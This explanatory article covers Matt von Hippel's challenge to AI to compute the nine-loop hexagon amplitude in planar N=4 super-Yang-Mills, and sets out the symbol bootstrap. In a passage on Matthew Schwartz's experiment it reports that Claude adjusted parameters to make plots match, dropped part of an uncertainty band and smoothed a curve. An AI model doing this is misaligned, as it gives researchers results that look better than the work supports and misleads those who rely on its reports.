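# Matt von Hippel's challenge to AI on scattering amplitudes and Claude's nine-loop answer

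## What is a scattering amplitude, and what does each loop add?

A scattering amplitude is a formula physicists use to compute the probability of each possible outcome when particles collide. Calculating amplitudes is a research field of its own. In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work in the field, used his blog, 4gravitons, to challenge AI companies to solve one of its big outstanding problems (*It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, 2026). Seven weeks later he wrote a guest post for Anthropic, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), about how its model Claude had solved one of them, the six-particle amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops.

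For any given set of momenta, an amplitude is a complex number, and the square of its size gives the relative likelihood of that outcome. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider near Geneva where physicists discovered the Higgs boson, the colliding particles are mostly quarks and gluons. Quarks are the matter inside protons, and gluons carry the strong force that holds the quarks together. The theory of that force is quantum chromodynamics (QCD). To predict how often a collision produces a Higgs boson, theorists start from amplitudes for quarks and gluons.

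### Loops

Nobody can write down a QCD amplitude exactly. Physicists instead expand it in powers of the coupling g, a number that measures how strongly the particles interact:

A = A⁽⁰⁾ + g²A⁽¹⁾ + g⁴A⁽²⁾ + g⁶A⁽³⁾ + …

The superscript counts loops. The term comes from Feynman diagrams, in which lines stand for particles and the points where lines meet stand for interactions. In the simplest diagrams, the lines branch like a tree. Momentum balances at every meeting point, so the momenta of the incoming and outgoing particles fix the momentum on every line in between. Adding one more internal line closes a loop. Momentum can run around the loop without changing anything outside it, so its value isn't fixed, and quantum mechanics requires an integral over all possible values of this four-component momentum. The extra line also adds two meeting points, which give the extra factor of g², so each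 loop is one more order of correction.

Loops can change a prediction substantially, even though the strong coupling at LHC energies is only about a tenth. When two gluons fuse into a Higgs boson, for example, the predicted rate grows by a factor of two or three between the leading term and the third correction beyond it. Lance Dixon, a theorist at SLAC in California, used this example in a talk, *AI for Theory Data* (2026), and called the leading term alone "terrible". Experiments at the LHC have also found no clear departure from the known laws of particle physics, so theorists do not know where a small one might appear, and they want more precise predictions for many processes at once.

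Von Hippel's rule of thumb, in his 4gravitons post, is that the work in a calculation typically grows exponentially or even factorially with the number of loops. This is partly because the number of ways to connect a diagram's meeting points grows roughly as the factorial of the number of points. The individual integrals also get harder. In QCD, theorists solve a huge system of linear equations to rewrite the many loop integrals in terms of a smaller set. They do this with specific numbers in place of the momenta, then repeat it with other numbers until they can reconstruct the general formula. According to Dixon, this takes most of the computing time in such calculations.

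That is why predictions for real collisions typically stop at two loops, with only the most advanced reaching three. For a Higgs boson produced together with a gluon, calculations stopped at two loops until Chen, Guan and Mistlberger reached three. They kept only the terms that dominate when the number of "colors", the charges of the strong force, is large. (This count leaves out the loop of top quarks through which gluons interact with the Higgs.) For two massless particles turning into four, the real-world relative of von Hippel's problem, the most advanced calculations reach two loops.

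### A theory that does not describe nature

Reaching eight loops, the record before Claude, required a theory that is easier to calculate with than QCD, called N=4 super-Yang-Mills. Yang-Mills theories, which include QCD, have force carriers that have color themselves and so interact with each other. "Super" stands for supersymmetry, a symmetry that relates particles of different spin, and "N=4" means that the theory has four copies of it, the maximum for a theory of this kind. N=4 super-Yang-Mills keeps QCD's gluons but replaces its quarks with four kinds of fermion, the family of particles that includes quarks and electrons, and six kinds of scalar, which are particles without spin. All of the theory's particles are massless and carry color the way a gluon does. Supersymmetry relates them so closely that Dixon describes the whole collection as "like one particle".

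Nature has three colors, but in the planar limit theorists let the number of colors N_c go to infinity while shrinking the coupling g_YM so that g_YM²N_c stays fixed. (This N_c is unrelated to the N in N=4.) Diagrams that can be drawn on a flat sheet of paper with no lines crossing then dominate, which is why the limit is called planar. There are far fewer of these diagrams, and their number grows only exponentially with the number of loops. The one remaining parameter is g² = g_YM²N_c/16π², in the convention of Papathanasiou (2022), *The SAGEX Review on Scattering Amplitudes Chapter 5*. Each loop in what follows carries a factor of this g².

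In QCD the loop expansion does not converge, and past some point further terms make the answer worse. The usual causes of this are absent or suppressed in planar N=4. Dixon and Li (2026), in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, expect the series there to converge as long as g² is below 1/16, with each coefficient eventually about −16 times the one before. At g² = 1/160, a late loop would contribute about a tenth as much as the one before it, with the opposite sign. This is still an expectation, because the ratios between successive coefficients of the six-particle amplitude have not settled everywhere by eight loops.

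Physicists study the N=4 theory, which describes no actual particles, partly for practice. Papathanasiou calls it the simplest interacting gauge theory in four dimensions (gauge theories are the broad class that includes QCD), and physicists have developed many of their modern methods for amplitudes on it. It also has a more direct link to QCD, though nobody fully understands that link. In the Higgs-plus-gluon process, the most intricate class of terms in the QCD result matches the corresponding N=4 result, and Dixon and Li report that the match still holds when checked against the new three-loop calculation. They also warn that the connection is not always precise, so an N=4 answer is a clue to part of the QCD answer but can't replace it.

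No experiment will ever measure the ninth loop of this theory. Theorists want an exact expression that covers all loops at once, and each new loop is another data point from which someone might guess the pattern. In a talk, *AI for amplitudes* (2026), the physicist Julie Pagès described such an expression as one of the field's holy grails.

### Why six particles is the first hard case

Physicists count incoming and outgoing particles together, so a six-particle amplitude covers, for example, two gluons colliding and four coming out. In planar N=4, we already know how the four- and five-particle amplitudes depend on the momenta at any number of loops, because the theory has an extra symmetry called dual conformal symmetry. Since momentum is conserved, the momenta p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on form a closed polygon when laid end to end, with corners xᵢ such that pᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ. Shifting or rotating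 this polygon leaves the physics unchanged in any theory. In planar N=4, rescaling it or turning it inside out also leaves the physics unchanged, once a standard factor is divided out.

For n particles, the n corners take 4n numbers to specify, since spacetime has four dimensions. Every edge is the momentum of a massless particle, which imposes one condition per edge and leaves 3n. The full set of symmetries has 15 parameters, so the amplitude can depend on 3n − 15 variables. (An ordinary theory of massless particles has only 10 such parameters, so its six-particle amplitudes depend on eight variables.) Since 3n − 15 is zero for five particles and negative for four, there are no variables in either case.

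The standard factor is there because loop integrals with massless particles diverge, when the momentum in the loop becomes very small or lines up with that of an outside particle. In 2005 Zvi Bern, Dixon and Vladimir Smirnov proposed a formula, now known as the BDS ansatz, that captures these infinities to all loops. It is essentially the exponential of the one-loop amplitude, multiplied by a function of the coupling that physicists also know to all loops and that begins

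g² − 2ζ₂g⁴ + 22ζ₄g⁶ − …

where ζ₂ is π²/6 and ζ₄ is π⁴/90. Divide the amplitude by the BDS formula and something finite remains, which has to respect the symmetry. With four or five particles there are no variables for it to depend on, so the BDS formula already contains all the dependence on momenta. With six particles there are three variables, and the remainder is a genuine function of them that somebody has to compute, loop by loop.

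The three variables are the cross ratios

u = s₁₂s₄₅ / (s₁₂₃s₃₄₅), v = s₂₃s₅₆ / (s₂₃₄s₄₅₆), w = s₃₄s₆₁ / (s₃₄₅s₅₆₁)

where s₁₂ means (p₁ + p₂)², s₁₂₃ means (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)², and so on. Since the polygon has six sides, physicists also call this the hexagon amplitude.

The six-particle amplitude has two versions because the particles have helicity, the component of spin along the direction of motion. A gluon's helicity is either positive or negative. With all particles treated as outgoing, supersymmetry makes the amplitude zero if every gluon, or every gluon but one, has positive helicity. The first nonzero case has two negative gluons and the rest positive, and is called maximally helicity violating, or MHV. With three negative gluons, the amplitude is next-to-MHV, or NMHV. Six particles allow no further versions, since the amplitude with four negative and two positive gluons is the mirror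 image of MHV. Supersymmetry then fixes the amplitudes for the fermions and scalars along with those for the gluons. Dixon and Li call the six-gluon MHV amplitude the simplest nontrivial one in the theory.

### The symbol: amplitudes as words

At one loop the MHV hexagon amplitude is short. With a slightly trimmed version of the BDS formula divided out, Papathanasiou gives it as a sum of three terms:

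Li₂(1 − 1/u) + Li₂(1 − 1/v) + Li₂(1 − 1/w)

Li₂ is the dilogarithm, a close relative of the ordinary logarithm. A logarithm comes from one integral. The dilogarithm comes from two, one nested inside the other:

Li₂(x) = ∫₀ˣ (dt/t) ∫₀ᵗ dt′/(1 − t′)

A function's weight is its number of nested integrals, so a logarithm has weight 1 and a dilogarithm has weight 2. The hexagon amplitude has weight 2L at L loops, which is 4 at two loops and 18 at nine. These functions are too unwieldy to write out and compare directly, so physicists encode each one as a symbol, a sum of words in a small alphabet, with each word multiplied by a numerical coefficient.

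The dilogarithm shows how to get there. Differentiate it once:

d Li₂(x) = −ln(1 − x) · d ln x

The quantity inside the last logarithm, x, is the final letter of the word. What multiplies it, −ln(1 − x), has weight 1. Differentiate that in turn and the result is −1 times d ln(1 − x), so the letter before x is 1 − x, and only the number −1 is left over. The symbol of the dilogarithm is therefore a single two-letter word with coefficient −1, which Pagès writes as

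S[Li₂(x)] = −(1 − x) ⊗ x

The sign ⊗ only separates the letters. Dixon compares the procedure to sequencing DNA, where a chemical reaction cuts one base at a time off the end of a strand. A function of weight 18 takes 18 steps and yields words of 18 letters. *The Steinmann Cluster Bootstrap for N=4 Super Yang-Mills Amplitudes* (2020), by Caron-Huot, Dixon, von Hippel and colleagues, gives the formal definition, which follows the same procedure. A function has weight m if its derivative is a sum of functions of weight m − 1, each multiplied by the derivative of the logarithm of a letter. The last letter of a word governs the derivative, while the first shows where the function has a branch point, a place where its value depends on the route taken around it. For the dilogarithm, the branch point is at x = 1, where the first letter, 1 − x, is zero.

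Letters combine the way logarithms do, so a product splits into a sum and a reciprocal flips the sign. Putting x = 1 − 1/u into the dilogarithm's symbol gives u ⊗ (1 − u) − u ⊗ u, and the same goes for v and w. The symbol of the whole one-loop hexagon amplitude therefore has six words of two letters each. Functions like the dilogarithm obey many identities, so two formulas that look nothing alike can be equal. The symbol turns those identities into simple algebra, as *Hexagon functions and the three-loop remainder function* (2013) explains, and this is a large part of its appeal.

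At higher loops the alphabet has nine letters, which Dixon and Liu list in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality* (2023): u, v, w, 1 − u, 1 − v, 1 − w, y_u, y_v and y_w. The last three are more complicated combinations of the cross ratios, and they turn into their own reciprocals under mirror reflection. Both the MHV and the NMHV amplitudes use this alphabet. Nine letters make 81 possible two-letter words and about 150 quadrillion 18-letter words. Most of these never occur, but many do. Dixon and Liu estimate that the number of functions needed to write the amplitude out explicitly grows about fivefold with each step in weight. Each loop adds two steps, so the number grows roughly 25-fold per loop. They estimate that the seven-loop result has around a billion terms.

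The symbol leaves out some information because differentiating throws away constants. Two functions that differ by, say, π² times a logarithm have the same symbol. Physicists still have to fix those constants before they can calculate a number for the amplitude from the momenta. In practice the symbol is most of the answer, and it also makes it possible to search for the amplitude without Feynman diagrams, by a method called the bootstrap.

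## What did von Hippel ask AI to do, and why in this field?

Von Hippel worked on the six-particle amplitude for years before he became a writer. Midway through his PhD, his advisor took a sabbatical and sent him to work with Lance Dixon, and he stayed in Dixon's field for the rest of his academic career, as he recalls in *At Lancefest* (2026), another post on 4gravitons. He finished the PhD at Stony Brook University in 2014, spent three years at the Perimeter Institute in Canada and became an assistant professor in Copenhagen, according to the NBIA's profile page, *Matt von Hippel*. Between 2013 and 2019 he co-wrote papers on this amplitude at every loop order from three to seven. The last, *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory* (2019), covered both six and seven loops. He did not work on the eight-loop record. He now freelances for Quanta Magazine, among others.

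He had also tried AI on his own research. In *Refining Integration-by-Parts Reduction of Feynman Integrals with Machine Learning*, von Hippel and Wilhelm (2025) looked for better ways to choose the equations that theorists solve to reduce loop integrals. In one of their methods, a language model wrote candidate programs and then improved on the best ones. Their methods rediscovered the best rules already in use and, in one example, found a slightly better one.

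In his follow-up post, *It Got to My Field* (2026), von Hippel says the idea for the challenge came out of conversations at Lancefest, a birthday conference for Dixon in Edinburgh in June 2026. He credits Anastasia Volovich of Brown University in particular. Volovich began her talk, *de Sitter Wavefunction from Quadrangular Polylogarithms* (2026), by recalling that in 2008 she, Dixon and five others computed the MHV six-particle amplitude at two loops, and only numerically. Dixon and his collaborators have since reached eight loops with exact results. On her slide, she called those results a benchmark "against which any 'AI takeover' should be measured".

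Von Hippel remembers the line as being about nine loops, which makes it a somewhat different test. The eight-loop answer was already published, so an AI that produced it might only be repeating it, but nobody had the nine-loop answer. Von Hippel also added a limit on computing power, which wasn't in Volovich's slides.

### The post of August 7

Von Hippel's post starts with a pattern he calls a meme, in which scholars seem to be skeptical of AI until it gets to their own field. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Go players could say that their game was too complex for a machine, until AlphaGo won. When AlphaFold overtook human experts at predicting how proteins fold, it had a large set of labeled protein structures to learn from, and people in other fields could point out that they had nothing like it. Then language models began to produce mathematics that impressed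 mathematicians. Experts now argue about whether AI can come up with new frameworks as well as counterexamples, and whether it can handle a fuzzier subject like physics.

Von Hippel knows he is about to do the same thing. He writes that scattering amplitudes are special and that he will "really start to worry" when AI does something meaningful in that field.

Specialization explains some of this pattern. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, a response to an OpenAI result in the same field, the physicist Krys describes being unable or hesitant to comment when asked about AI's advances elsewhere in science. Von Hippel describes a similar difficulty in his guest post for Anthropic. Some well-informed people had told him that superintelligence was a few years away, while others, equally well informed, had told him that language models were close to the limit of their abilities.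 He didn't feel able to choose between them. He wanted to see a model make progress on a problem he knew was hard because he had tried something similar.

One result that would count, according to von Hippel's 4gravitons post, is determining whether N=8 supergravity diverges at seven loops. Supergravity combines gravity with supersymmetry, and N=8 is the version with the most supersymmetry. In theories of gravity, loop integrals can become infinite when the momentum running around the loop is very large, and each new infinity of this kind brings in a new constant that the theory can't predict. Nobody knows whether this ever happens in N=8 supergravity. Zvi Bern's slides from the same birthday conference, *Gravity Adventures with Lance* (2026), list this question among the remaining puzzles, along with the loop order at which a divergence would appear.

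Another option is the six-particle amplitude in N=4 super-Yang-Mills at nine loops. The goal here is an explicit function, whereas the supergravity question has a yes-or-no answer. Von Hippel would also accept one loop beyond the state of the art in gravitational-wave physics (around four loops in mid-2026) or in collider physics. He doesn't specify a process or quantity for either field, and in the post's closing line he asks only for the supergravity and N=4 results.

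He writes that all of these problems are computationally hard. In principle, researchers could solve any of them with known methods and no new ideas if they had a lot more computing power.

### The "student-level" results he set aside

Von Hippel excluded the "student-level results" that had already come out. He doesn't name them in the post, but he had earlier compared the AI's part in an OpenAI paper on gluons to a student project. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had also used students as the point of comparison for his own work with Claude.

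The gluon paper is by Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. It concerns amplitudes at tree level, meaning with no loops at all, in which one gluon has negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity. A standard argument makes these zero. To see where it can fail, split each massless momentum into a product of two two-component vectors, λ and λ̃. Any two particles i and j then have two brackets, ⟨ij⟩ made from the λs and [ij] made from the λ̃s, and

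(pᵢ + pⱼ)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij]

The standard argument divides by some of the ⟨ij⟩ brackets, so it fails if those are zero. In ordinary spacetime, [ij] would then be zero too. But with complex momenta, or in a mathematical spacetime with two time dimensions, every ⟨ij⟩ can be zero while the [ij] are not. The amplitude is nonzero in this "half-collinear" alignment. For general momenta, the textbook answer still holds, as *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) shows.

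The human authors chose the problem and worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. The formulas grew from two terms for four gluons to 32 terms for six. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them for a special case, in which one negative-helicity gluon decays into positive-helicity ones, and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Without the standard factors, the amplitude in this case is always +1, −1 or 0. An internal OpenAI model then arrived at the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). The physicists spent another week checking the solution by hand and writing the paper, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). They had tried ChatGPT on the problem the previous spring, and Andrew Strominger, one of the authors, said it "just fumbled".

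Alex Lupsasca, a co-author who works at OpenAI, told the Harvard Gazette that this was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics made by an AI. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, makes a more limited claim. It credits the model with a formula the humans hadn't found, but credits the insight about where to look to earlier work by Edward Witten and by Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich, who later proposed the eight-loop benchmark.

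Von Hippel assessed each step of the AI's contribution in *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like*. He thought the general formula was pretty easy to guess from the simplified cases, and that most students could have done the simplification with standard software, perhaps after a couple of weeks on a first attempt. A student would have been less likely to restrict the problem to a special case, because they wouldn't know that such a limited result was worth publishing. But language models often drift from what they were asked to do, so he wasn't sure the model had a good reason for the restriction.

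The proof interested von Hippel more. It begins with ideas from time-ordered perturbation theory, an old-fashioned technique that none of the authors regularly use. A student who did this would have shown real initiative, because they would have had to talk to people other than their advisor. A language model hasn't learned from one advisor's papers as a student has, so von Hippel found the idea potentially useful but not impressive in the same way. He judged that the 12-hour run had done roughly what an unusually bright student might contribute over several months. The model's role was also familiar to him. Senior researchers notice something odd and calculate a few messy cases, then a student tidies up and generalizes. Alfredo Guevara, one of the authors, had played much the same role when von Hippel helped mentor him as a master's student.

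He acknowledged that this verdict was partly guesswork. OpenAI had published neither the prompts nor the output for the gluon work, so he couldn't tell how much the humans had steered the model. He also wanted to know whether it had succeeded on the first try and what the run had cost.

OpenAI was more open about the sequel. In March 2026 the same five authors extended the result to gravity in Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it for the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the particles that would carry gravity. It solved the problem with a theorem about counting trees in networks, and drafted the paper too, according to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), which links to a transcript. For five gravitons the general formula has 44 terms when written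 out in full. In a special region like the one for gluons, it collapses to

([21] + [31] + [41]) ([32] + [42]) [43]

The humans again checked the derivation, which took up much of the time between the two papers. The model did more here than in the gluon paper, but it was following a worked example, and the problem again had no loops.

Schwartz described a different kind of experiment in a guest post for Anthropic in March 2026 (Schwartz, *Vibe physics*). He tested whether he could guide Claude Opus 4.5 through a whole research calculation using only text prompts. He picked a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student that he was confident he could do himself. It concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. The usual approximations break down at one kink in the distribution of this number, and the task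 was to correct the prediction there.

None of the leading models produced the finished paper when asked for it in a single prompt. Schwartz then had three models draft a 102-task plan and took Claude through it. Claude had a professional-looking draft after a few days, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match. In one plot it had dropped part of the uncertainty because the band looked too wide, and then smoothed the curve. The central formula was also wrong because Claude had carried it over unchanged from a different physical system. Schwartz took hours to find this error, and Claude fixed it after he pointed it out. He also had GPT and Gemini check the work, and in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

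The paper took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. The speedup depended on an expert who could tell when the answer was wrong, and Schwartz concluded that AI was not yet doing science end to end.

Von Hippel wanted a different kind of test from these three projects, none of which was limited by computing power. The two OpenAI papers are about formulas that people can check by hand, and Schwartz reports using a little over 40 hours of processor time on local computers.

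### Why computing power was the test

Von Hippel thinks AI in science should be judged by what its ideas accomplish, and in particular by whether it can do things that seem to need too much computing power. Most of the argument is instead about whether AI can have genuinely new ideas. Computation seemed to him a more solid measure because, as he writes in the guest post, nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it.

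His reasoning in the 4gravitons post goes roughly as follows:

1. Some of the most frightening things people imagine AI doing would seem to take more computing power than anyone can build. His examples are designing self-replicating nanobots from computer models of molecules, and manipulating people irresistibly by simulating their minds.
2. Critics have used this to argue that such scenarios are impossible.
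3. If AI is ever going to do these things, or something like them, it will need an approach that somehow gets around the computing.
4. The big problems in scattering amplitudes are also short of computing power. Researchers have methods that would work in principle, but can't afford to run them.
5. An AI that solved one of these problems with an academic's computers would therefore have got around a limit of this sort, and the critics' defense would be weaker.

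Von Hippel's post leaves the link between amplitudes and nanobots mostly implicit. He says AI companies need to tackle a problem like the nine-loop one if they want to impress or scare people like him. He doesn't claim that solving it would make any of the scenarios likely, or that failing to would rule them out.

### What the three conditions leave open

The challenge takes up two sentences near the end of the post and has three conditions. The AI has to solve "one of the scattering amplitudes field's big outstanding problems", do so with "the kinds of computer resources an academic has access to", and show that "a computational limit everyone expected to be a problem doesn't actually matter". Von Hippel set no deadline, named no judge, and didn't say how anyone should check an answer.

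Von Hippel is fairly specific about which problem to solve, but he leaves some details open even for nine loops. He never mentions the planar limit, though he presumably meant it, since the eight-loop record was planar. He also doesn't say whether the MHV amplitude would be enough or the NMHV amplitude is needed too, or whether a solver could stop at the symbol without fixing the missing constants.

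He gives no figure for an academic's resources, in money or processor hours, but his other writing suggests a wide range. In *At Lancefest* he remembers running calculations overnight on a cluster of twenty machines, while Dixon got further ahead of him with a laptop. In his 4gravitons coverage of the field's main 2026 conference, he mentions a calculation that took 100,000 processor hours as an example of work with "genuine supercomputers". Even that might qualify on a generous reading, since many academics can apply for time on a supercomputer. It's also unclear whether the limit covers only the calculation itself, or also the computing power an AI model uses to reason and write code, and the power used to train it. Training took far more than any academic has, so a limit on the calculation alone would be much easier to meet than a limit on everything.

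Von Hippel's post also doesn't specify how much human help is allowed. The phrase "Show that an AI can" suggests that the AI should do most of the work, but it could cover both a single prompt and daily supervision like Schwartz's. Von Hippel seems to have expected physicists to be involved to some extent. In *It Got to My Field* he writes that AI companies had usually talked to an academic before trying to solve a problem, and that he assumed they would do the same here.

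The condition about the computational limit is the hardest to pin down, because the limit could turn out not to matter for two reasons. An AI might find a new method that needs much less computing, or the known methods might need less computing than people thought, so that the AI only has to carry them out. The argument about nanobots and simulated minds fits the first case better, since it depends on an AI getting around a real obstacle. Von Hippel says in the follow-up that he, too, thought the problem would need a novel technique to avoid the heavy computation. But he never required a new technique, and he had said himself that the known methods would work in principle. He also didn't estimate how much computing the ninth loop should take, so his post contains no number to compare a result with.

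## How do physicists find the six-particle amplitude without Feynman diagrams?

Physicists list every function the amplitude could be and eliminate those that break a known rule until only one is left, a method they call a bootstrap. The idea of rebuilding amplitudes from basic principles is about half a century old, according to *Hexagon functions and the three-loop remainder function*. In *Bootstrapping the three-loop hexagon* (2011), Dixon, Drummond and Henn used it to find almost all of the symbol of the MHV amplitude at three loops. *The four-loop remainder function and multi-Regge behavior at NNLLA* (2014) gave the full four-loop answer without needing to look at the loop integrals. The words of a symbol don't correspond to individual diagrams, as *Transforming the Bootstrap* (2024) points out.

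The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the alphabet. For six particles, it consists of the nine letters listed in the first section.
2. Write the ansatz, a sum of all candidate functions of weight 2L, each multiplied by an unknown rational number.
3. Turn each rule into equations for the unknown numbers. Nearly all of these equations are linear.
4. Solve them by computer. For the biggest systems, the computer works with remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers short, and recovers the exact fractions at the end.
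5. Compare the result with any predictions that weren't needed to find it.

Physicists read the alphabet's nine letters off the two-loop answer and conjectured that no new ones would appear at higher loops. If the conjecture were wrong, the equations would probably have no solution, because there are many more equations than unknowns. At four loops the known limits already overdetermine the symbol, which *Hexagon functions* counts as strong evidence for the alphabet.

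Physicists build long words from shorter ones, one letter at a time, and apply the rules about neighboring letters at each step, so they never have to write out most of the 150 quadrillion 18-letter words.

### The rules

Integrability is the requirement that a sum of words be the symbol of an actual function. The single word u ⊗ v, with u and v independent, fails this requirement. Its function would have derivative (ln u)/v with respect to v and zero with respect to u. But if a function doesn't depend on u, its derivative with respect to v can't either, so no such function exists. The sum u ⊗ v + v ⊗ u is integrable because it is the symbol of ln u · ln v. In general, differentiating with respect to u and then v has to give the same result as differentiating in the opposite order.

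The first-entry condition limits where the amplitude can have branch points. These occur at energies where a group of neighboring particles could have come from real intermediate particles rather than the fleeting ones inside a loop. When all the particles are massless, that energy is zero, so branch points can only occur where quantities like s₁₂ or s₁₂₃ vanish. When one of them vanishes, u, v or w becomes zero or infinite, but none of them has to vanish at u = 1. Every word therefore has to begin with u, v or w.

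The Steinmann relations are about pairs of thresholds. Particles 1, 2 and 3 can form one intermediate group and particles 2, 3 and 4 another, but these groups overlap without either containing the other, and an amplitude can't have a branch cut for one followed by a branch cut for the other. To make use of this, physicists replace u, v and w by the letters

a = u/(vw), b = v/(wu), c = w/(uv)

because each of these contains only one of the three independent three-particle energies. The rule then becomes that a, b and c never stand next to a different one of the three. The original relations cover only the first two letters of a word. *Six-Gluon Amplitudes*, the 2019 paper on six and seven loops, applies them at every position, and Caron-Huot and colleagues describe this extended version as equivalent to cluster adjacency, a rule from pure mathematics about which letters can be neighbors. Together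 with integrability and the first-entry condition, it leaves 40 independent pairs of neighboring letters out of 81. (It also explains the trimmed BDS formula from the first section. The full formula contains three-particle energies, so dividing by it would spoil the rule.)

The last-entry condition comes from supersymmetry, which relates derivatives of the six-particle amplitude to a seven-particle amplitude with one loop fewer. For some combinations of derivatives, the seven-particle side is zero, so an MHV word can end only in (1 − u)/u, (1 − v)/v, (1 − w)/w or one of the three y letters.

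Symmetry is the easiest rule to state. Renumbering the particles around the hexagon, forwards or backwards, can't change the MHV amplitude, so swapping u, v and w must leave it the same. Mirror reflection can't change it either.

The remaining rules concern special arrangements of the momenta, where physicists know the answer by other means:

- In the collinear limit, two neighboring particles become parallel and behave like one. The six-particle amplitude has to turn into the five-particle amplitude, which the BDS formula gives exactly, times a universal factor.
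- In the multi-Regge limit, two very energetic particles collide and four come out, widely spread along the direction of the beam. The amplitude then splits into simpler pieces that physicists know to all loops.
- The flux-tube expansion describes what happens close to the collinear limit. In planar N=4, an MHV amplitude is equivalent to a Wilson loop, which measures how the force field responds to a charge carried around the polygon of momenta. The field forms a tube between edges of the polygon, and departures from the collinear limit correspond to excitations moving along the tube. Physicists can calculate the energies of these excitations at any value of the coupling.

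The flux-tube expansion is the most powerful of the three. It is a series in T, a small quantity that measures the distance from the collinear limit, and in principle it supplies unlimited data at every loop order. But each further power of T is harder to calculate, so physicists still need the bootstrap, which uses a few terms of the series to determine the amplitude everywhere.

*Six-Gluon Amplitudes* records how many unknowns the MHV amplitude has left after each rule:

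| Rule applied | Two loops | Four loops | Six loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate functions | 27 | 372 | about 3,692 |
| Symmetry | 7 | 66 | 567 |
| Last entry | 4 | 30 | 236 |
| Collinear limit | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Multi-Regge limit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flux tube, order T | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flux tube, order T² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts leave out one or two unknowns that belong to an overall constant. The candidates in the top row already satisfy integrability, the first-entry condition and the Steinmann rule. Through five loops, the collinear and multi-Regge limits are enough to fix the remaining unknowns. At six loops, one unknown remains after both limits because it multiplies a function called Z that vanishes in both. No function of this kind exists with fewer than 12 letters. A similar function appears at seven loops, and physicists removed it by requiring mild behavior near the origin, where u,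 v and w all go to zero. The flux-tube predictions then confirmed this choice.

Other bootstraps also determine every unknown before using all their rules. *Bootstrapping the Four-Point NMHV Stress-Tensor Form Factor* (2026), a three-loop calculation in the same theory, starts with 163,809 unknowns and determines them all without using two of its rules, so those two serve as checks.

### A simpler relative with three particles

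Physicists can also find the six-particle amplitude indirectly, through a form factor, and Claude later used both this route and the direct one. A form factor is like an amplitude except that a local operator, acting at a single point in spacetime, produces the particles. The closest process in nature is a Higgs boson decaying into three gluons. The top quarks that connect the Higgs to the gluons are so heavy that physicists can treat the connection as a point. *Recurrent Features of Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super Yang-Mills Theory* (2025) describes the three-gluon form factor as the N=4 version of this decay.

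If q is the total momentum of the three particles, the form factor depends on the ratios

u = s₁₂/q², v = s₂₃/q², w = s₃₁/q²

These are different from the amplitude's cross ratios, which will have hats from here on: û, v̂ and ŵ. Since the particles are massless, q² = s₁₂ + s₂₃ + s₃₁, so u + v + w = 1 and only two of the ratios are independent. The alphabet has six letters. Three of them have the same form as the letters in the Steinmann rule, so a is u/(vw), b is v/(wu) and c is w/(uv). The other three are

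d = (1 − u)/u, e = (1 − v)/v and f = (1 − w)/w

*Bootstrapping a Stress-Tensor Form Factor through Eight Loops* (Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules for these letters. Words begin with a, b or c, for the same reason as before, and end with d, e or f. The letter a is never next to d, b is never next to e, and c is never next to f. Two different letters from d, e and f are never next to each other. One more rule, about triples of letters, matters only for longer words.

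### From 36 words to one answer

At one loop the words have two letters, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 of them, few enough to do the whole bootstrap by hand.

1. **First letter.** Only words that begin with a, b or c survive, which leaves 18.
2. **Last letter.** Only words that end with d, e or f survive, which leaves nine.
3. **Neighbors.** The words a ⊗ d, b ⊗ e and c ⊗ f drop out, which leaves six: a ⊗ e, a ⊗ f, b ⊗ d, b ⊗ f, c ⊗ d and c ⊗ e.

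The remaining rules relate the six coefficients to each other without eliminating any word outright, so from here on the count is the number of coefficients that are still free.

**Integrability** comes next. Consider b ⊗ d alone, with u and v as the independent variables and w = 1 − u − v. The letter d contains only u, so the function would have zero derivative with respect to v. Its derivative with respect to u would be ln b times the u-derivative of ln d, which is −1/(u(1 − u)). But ln b depends on v, and its v-derivative is 1/v + 1/w = (1 − u)/(vw). The two orders of differentiation therefore disagree by

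(1 − u)/(vw) × 1/(u(1 − u)) = 1/(uvw)

The other five words give the same mismatch, up to a sign. The sign is the same for b ⊗ d, c ⊗ e and a ⊗ f, and opposite for c ⊗ d, a ⊗ e and b ⊗ f. For the mismatches to cancel, the coefficients in each group must have the same sum. This is one equation for six coefficients, so five are free.

**Branch cuts** impose a further condition. No word begins with d, but a word that ends with d can produce an unwanted branch point at u = 1, since d contains 1 − u. To prevent this, whatever multiplies d must vanish as u goes to 1 and v and w go to 0. If b ⊗ d has coefficient B and c ⊗ d has coefficient C, then B ln b + C ln c must vanish in this limit. Since ln b approaches ln(v/w) and ln c approaches −ln(v/w), B = C. Likewise, the two words ending in e must have equal coefficients, and so must the two ending in f. These three equations imply the one from integrability,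 so they remove only two more unknowns and leave three.

**Symmetry** then makes all three pairs equal, because relabeling the particles turns one pair into another. One unknown number k is left:

k (a ⊗ e + a ⊗ f + b ⊗ d + b ⊗ f + c ⊗ d + c ⊗ e)

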